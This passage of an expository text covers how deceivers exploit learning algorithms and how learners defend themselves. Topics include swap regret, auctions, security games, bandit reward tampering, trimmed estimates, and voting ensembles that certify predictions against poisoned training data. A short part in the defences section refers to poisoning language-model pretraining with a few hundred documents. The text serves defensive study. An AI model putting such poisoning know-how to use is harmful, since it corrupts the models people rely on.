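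Having a model doesn't guarantee success either. If the learner gets information that the deceiver can't see, the deceiver's model of the learner gradually becomes less accurate unless she can correct it by watching what the learner does. Ornik and Topcu's robber, for example, earned less when she couldn't see which bank the cops suspected.

The learner might respond by making its action probabilities hard to predict. Randomizing alone isn't enough, because a deceiver can plan against known probabilities. Multiplicative weights randomizes in every round and still loses heavily in Deng and colleagues' game. The learner could instead let its probabilities depend on tiny details of the past. If every error in the deceiver's model doubled each round, a model accurate to one part in a million would be useless after about 20 rounds. However, a rule that sensitive would also react strongly to details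 irrelevant to the right choice.

The stranger could go further and ignore the past completely, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet. Nobody could lure him, but the shark could play well in every round and earn 3 a round on average, more than the 2.5 she gets by deceiving a stranger who remembers one round. He would also earn about 0.5 a round instead of nothing. But he would earn more, just over 1 a round, by never betting, even though that would make him perfectly predictable.

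## Measuring and reducing a learner's exposure

A simulated deception shows only that a deceiver can gain at least as much as it did in the simulation. To call a learner safe, a defender also needs an upper bound on what the deceiver can gain from any sequence of moves.

The two can lie far apart. Here again is the game in which Deng and colleagues showed that a deceiver can beat the Stackelberg value V, which is zero:

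| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the learner uses follow-the-leader for 1,000 rounds, with ties going to the leftmost column. A tester who tries only fixed mixed strategies finds none that earns more than zero on average. Playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 earns 898 in total. No round yields more than 2, so after these tests the worst case could be anywhere between 898 and 2,000. The dynamic program over counts, which needs about half a million entries, shows that the maximum is 898.

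If exact search is too slow, a defender must use a looser upper bound. If payoffs are never negative and the learner has limited memory, the defender can double the result of the half-payoff algorithm from Ahmadi and colleagues to get one. The defender can also derive a bound from the learner's regret. For poisoning, the defender may be able to find a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a given budget reaches its goal. Huang and Zhu did this for small false costs in the reservoir.

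A regret argument has to use the regret bound that the rule guarantees against every sequence, because the regret observed in a test applies only to that test.

An exposure estimate is hard to interpret without its assumptions. The table lists what to report, with the entries for the example above.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | The exact rule, including memory, learning rate and ties | Follow-the-leader with full memory, ties to the left |
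| Permitted moves | Everything the deceiver can choose or alter | Top or Bottom in each round |
| Budget | The limit on her moves, or the penalty for each one | None |
| Horizon | The number of rounds she plans for | 1,000 |
| Benchmark | What she could earn without deception | V = 0 per round |
| Bounds | The best deception found, the upper bound, and the gap | 898 and 898, so no gap |

The defender should also report what the learner earns when nobody is deceiving it. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* that a bidder who always bids zero gives a manipulative seller no revenue, but that bidder also earns very little.

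### Swap regret with three actions

In the example, follow-the-leader's ordinary regret is only 1. Its swap regret, which allows a different substitute for each action, is much higher.

| Learner played | Rounds | Deceiver played | Learner earned | Best substitute | Substitute would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 551 | Top 500 times, Bottom 51 times | −1 | Right | 0 |
| Right | 449 | Bottom 449 times | 0 | Middle | 449 |

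The learner's swap regret is 1 + 449 = 450, and the deceiver's total can't exceed twice that. If she plays Bottom in a share p of the rounds when the learner plays Right, she averages 4p − 2 in those rounds, and the learner would have averaged 2p − 1 more by playing Middle. So every 2 points she gains there add at least 1 point to the learner's swap regret. She can't gain in the other rounds, because she earns nothing when the learner plays Left and loses 2 when it plays Middle. Her limit here is therefore 900, and she earns 898.

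A learner can keep its swap regret low with a separate record for each of its own actions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains the effect on this game. When the learner first moves from Left to Right, its record for Right is empty. One round of Bottom adds −1 for Left, 1 for Middle and 0 for Right, so Middle immediately looks better. Follow-the-leader, by contrast, keeps playing Right because Middle's total still includes its losses from the first 500 rounds.

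The standard method is due to Blum and Mansour. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) describe a version of it in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*. The learner runs one copy of multiplicative weights for each action, and the copy for action a recommends substitutes for a. Let Q(a, b) be the probability with which this copy recommends b. In each round, the learner plays a mixed strategy x that satisfies

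$$x=xQ.$$

Following every copy's recommendation would leave x unchanged. The learner then multiplies the round's payoffs by x(a) and gives the result to the copy for action a to learn from. The learner earns exactly what the copies' recommendations earn, so if every copy has low regret, no substitution of one action for another could have gained it much.

With n actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, adding up the regret of the copies gives a swap regret of at most

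$$\frac{n\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2},$$

or √(2nT ln n) at the best learning rate η. The next table applies this limit to the three-action game.

| Rounds | Best total against follow-the-leader | Most she can earn against the low-swap-regret learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 898 | 162 |
| 10,000 | 8,998 | 513 |
| 1,000,000 | 899,998 | 5,135 |

The last column is twice the limit on swap regret. In the longest game it comes to about 0.005 points a round.

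### Why the guarantee holds in every game

Deng and colleagues proved that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, a deceiver can earn at most about V per round against a learner with vanishing swap regret. To prove this, they group the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let n_b be the number of rounds in which the learner played it, α_b the deceiver's average strategy in those rounds, and r_b how much more per round the learner would have earned in them by playing the best substitute for b. The swap regret is the sum of n_b r_b over all the learner's actions.

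If r_b is zero, b is a best reply to α_b. The deceiver could have announced α_b and received the same reply, so by the definition of the Stackelberg value she averages at most V in those rounds. If r_b is positive, she may average more. Hartline shows that the excess is at most C r_b, where C is a constant that depends on the payoff table. Her total is therefore at most

$$\sum_b n_b\,(V+C\,r_b)=TV+C\times\text{swap regret}.$$

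When the swap regret grows more slowly than T, the last term becomes negligible per round. In the three-action game, V is 0 and C is 2, so the limit is twice the swap regret.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that vanishing swap regret is also necessary for a no-regret rule to prevent a deceiver, whatever her payoffs, from gaining noticeably by changing her strategy over time.

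### What the protection costs

A learner with low swap regret may learn more slowly. Multiplicative weights limits ordinary regret to √(2T ln n), which is smaller than the Blum–Mansour limit on swap regret by a factor of √n. The Blum–Mansour learner therefore needs n times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the limits are about 303 for ordinary regret and 3,035 (0.3 a round) for swap regret. The Blum–Mansour learner also has to store n² numbers instead of n, and find an x that satisfies x = xQ in every round.

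The constant C can be very large, as Hartline shows with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero, because the learner plays Right if the deceiver announces any chance of playing Up. But if ε is 0.01, the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up, while the deceiver earns 1, so C is 100. If the learner uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate chosen for 10,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, and the deceiver plays Up in every round, the deceiver earns about 3,600 points and the learner loses only 36. The learner has two actions, so its low regret ensures low swap regret. Even so, the general limit rules out nothing until the game is longer than about 28,000 rounds. If the learner knew that its payoffs never exceeded 0.01, it could learn 100 times as fast, but not in a larger game where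 other payoffs were close to 1.

Low swap regret also doesn't keep the deceiver's payoff below V. In the pool hall with a prize of 5, the shark can still earn nearly 2.5 a round from a stranger with low swap regret by playing badly slightly more than half the time. The stranger earns about 0.5 a round, less than he would get by never betting.

### Private values and auctions

In a *Bayesian game*, a player has private information that can change every round, such as how much a buyer values an item. The seller studied by Braverman and colleagues exploits buyers who learn separately at each value, so a learner's guarantee has to cover its whole plan for responding to different values. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour and colleagues extended the theory to these games using a stronger measure called polytope swap regret.

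According to Collina and colleagues, later work showed that low *profile swap regret* is necessary and sufficient to stop a deceiver from gaining by changing her strategy over time. Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret low, but calculating it from a finished record of play is computationally difficult. An auditor who has only the learner's history may therefore be unable to check whether the regret was low.

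There is a less demanding solution for auctions. Cai and colleagues consider a buyer who bids in T first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. When they adapt Braverman and colleagues' protected rule to a continuous range of values, its regret grows like T^(7/8), compared with √T for ordinary bidding algorithms. Ignoring constants, the protected rule's regret over a million auctions is about 178,000, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary algorithms. The protected rule also needs more computation per round as T grows.

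Their alternative treats the buyer's whole bidding plan as one decision about how often to make each bid. The learner minimizes *linearized regret*, which is calculated by replacing each auction's payoff curve with a straight line that touches it at the learner's current plan. The seller's revenue can exceed that of the best one-off auction by at most the linearized regret against always bidding zero. Standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, can keep this regret on the order of √T.

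Cai and colleagues show that ordinary regret still isn't enough by constructing a case in which the buyer's regret is negative but the seller collects an extra amount proportional to T. Their guarantee also relies on the structure of first-price auctions, so it doesn't replace swap regret in other games.

### Rules that no other rule dominates

A learner may care more about its own payoff than about limiting the deceiver's. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by the learner's payoff. The learner knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. It commits to a rule, and the opponent plays the best possible plan against that rule. One rule *dominates* another if, in a long game, the learner never does noticeably worse with the first rule, whatever the opponent's payoffs, and does noticeably better for at least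 one set of them. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule dominates it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every rule with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights and related rules are not Pareto-optimal in large classes of games.

The proof uses the rule's *menu*, the set of average outcomes that an opponent can bring about in a long game. All rules with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, so an opponent can achieve the same averages against any of them. A no-regret rule whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal if and only if the worst outcomes for the learner are the same on its menu as on that shared menu.

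In Deng and colleagues' game, a mean-based rule can make an additional bad outcome possible. If the opponent plays Top and then Bottom, the learner averages about zero. This is the lowest average a no-regret learner can get in the game, because Right always gives it zero. A learner with low swap regret can also average zero, but never by playing Right against only Bottom.

A learner can also sensibly choose a rule without low swap regret, since infinitely many such rules are Pareto-optimal. The rule that dominates multiplicative weights is often one of them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite work on contracts in which both sides earn more if the learner uses a rule that its opponent can manipulate. They suggest that designers start from the low-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would help the learner. Their later paper on unknown opponents gives an efficient way to find the rule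 that earns the most against the worst of several possible opponents.

These comparisons assume an opponent who can find the best plan. Finding it can be NP-hard, so a dominated rule might do better in practice than the theory predicts.

### Several learners facing one deceiver

Low swap regret protects a single learner, but a deceiver can still exploit several such learners together. In an example from Collina and colleagues, the deceiver chooses 0 or 1 in each round, and two learners each try to match her choice. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method and randomize independently. The deceiver earns a payoff of 1 whenever the learners' choices differ from each other.

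If she alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds, so they differ about half the time and she earns almost 0.5 a round. If she tosses a fair coin each round, one number gets ahead by chance and both learners lean the same way in response, so they differ less often. The proof shows that alternating beats every fixed strategy by at least about 0.00001 a round in long games. A rough calculation puts its advantage over the fair coin near 0.014 a round.

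Collina and colleagues give the learners a joint method that removes this advantage without shared random numbers. In every round, each learner uses the public history to compute the same Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. No fast method is known for finding one in general, and they prove that no fast method can protect the learners in every game unless a fast randomized method exists for finding approximate equilibria. A learner can also check whether the others are following the joint method, and switch to a rule that protects its own swap regret if they aren't.

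### Other defences

Limiting the probability of any one action makes a learner's response less extreme. Balcan, Blum and Chen (2018) study players under such a limit in *Diversified Strategies for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Multiagent Systems*, and find that it can even lead to equilibria with higher total welfare. The pool hall shows the trade-off for a single learner. Suppose a stranger who remembers one round follows his usual rule as closely as the limit allows. With a prize of 5, the shark earns the following amounts per round:

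| Highest probability allowed | Shark alternates badly and well | Shark always plays well |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |

A limit of 75 per cent holds the shark's earnings down best. With a lower limit, the stranger has to bet so often that the shark no longer needs to deceive him. The limit costs the stranger about 0.25 a round against a shark who always plays well.

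A bandit learner can defend itself by assuming that an attacker changes each option's rewards by at most C in total. After N trials, those changes can shift the option's average by at most C/N, so the learner adds C/N to its margin of error. With C = 500 and a true gap of 1 between two options, it tries the worse option about 1,000 times before it can be confident, which is a small fraction of a million rounds. Jun and colleagues' million-round attack, which changed rewards by less than 500 in total, would no longer work. But the guarantee fails if the total change exceeds C, and a larger C means more wasted trials when nobody is attacking.

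*Trimmed estimates* protect an average by discarding extreme values. Suppose a learner averages 100 readings that are all close to 10, and an attacker replaces five of them with 1,000. The plain average rises to about 60. If the learner discards the five highest and five lowest readings, every remaining reading lies between the smallest and largest genuine ones, whatever values the attacker chose. If the attacker replaces six readings instead, one false reading remains after trimming and the average rises to about 21. Trimming also discards genuine extremes, which may matter. In the microcredit trial, a few businesses with extreme results could decide whether the average effect looked positive.

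A defender can certify a prediction against poisoned training data by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. If each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, each added example can change at most one vote. One changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by 2, so k added examples can't change the result if the lead is greater than 2k. With 50 models and a vote of 35 to 15, the prediction is certified against up to nine added examples.

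The method becomes expensive for large models. Certifying an answer against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require it to win by more than 500 votes, so the defender would have to pretrain more than 500 models, each on less than 0.2 per cent of the data.

Keeping the update rule secret makes the deceiver's planning harder but puts no upper bound on the learner's exposure. Playing Top and then Bottom works against every mean-based learner, and a deceiver with a list of candidate rules can find a profitable plan by experiment. In *The Art of Manipulation*, Nguyen and Sinha (2022) report that attackers still gained significantly when their assumptions about the defender's calculations were wrong.

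### Security games

Nguyen and Sinha study *security games*, in which a defender spreads limited patrols over several targets. Such models have helped protect an airport, ferries and national parks. In the parks, rangers repeatedly fit a model of poachers' behaviour to past attacks and use it to plan new patrols. A calculating attacker can imitate a careless one, accepting smaller gains now so that later patrols leave better targets unguarded.

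Nguyen and Sinha's program plans the whole series of attacks at once. It calculates how a small change in the attacks would alter the model the defender fits and the patrols that follow, then adjusts the plan in the direction that most increases the attacker's gain. The program can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would be better, so Nguyen and Sinha run it from several starting points and keep the best result. In their experiments, the attacker gained substantially and the defender lost significantly.

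These searches don't provide an upper bound. They also allow fractional numbers of attacks, so a plan's score is a reliable lower bound only after an analyst rounds them to whole numbers and simulates the result.

The earlier example of one guard and two shops, with goods worth 3 and 1, shows what a defender gains by expecting deception. Suppose that each week the defender posts the guard at the shop where, judging by the previous week's attacks, he would prevent the greater loss. After a week of attacks on the second shop, the guard is there, so the robber takes 3 per attack from the first. The next week the guard moves to the first shop, and the robber takes 1 per attack from the second. The table compares this defender with two others.

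| Defender | Loss per attack, robber plans against her | Loss per attack, robber chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Follows last week's attacks | 2 | About 0.5 |
| Guards the first shop 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Multiplicative weights, 10,000 attacks | At most 0.77 | About 0.5 |

The fixed strategy is safe but can't take advantage of a robber who really is careless. Multiplicative weights does almost as well against the deceiver and also adapts to the careless robber. Its limit of 0.77 depends only on the defender's own losses, so it applies regardless of the robber's goals. But if he values the goods differently from her, that limit no longer caps his gain, and she would need low swap regret to keep it to about his Stackelberg value.
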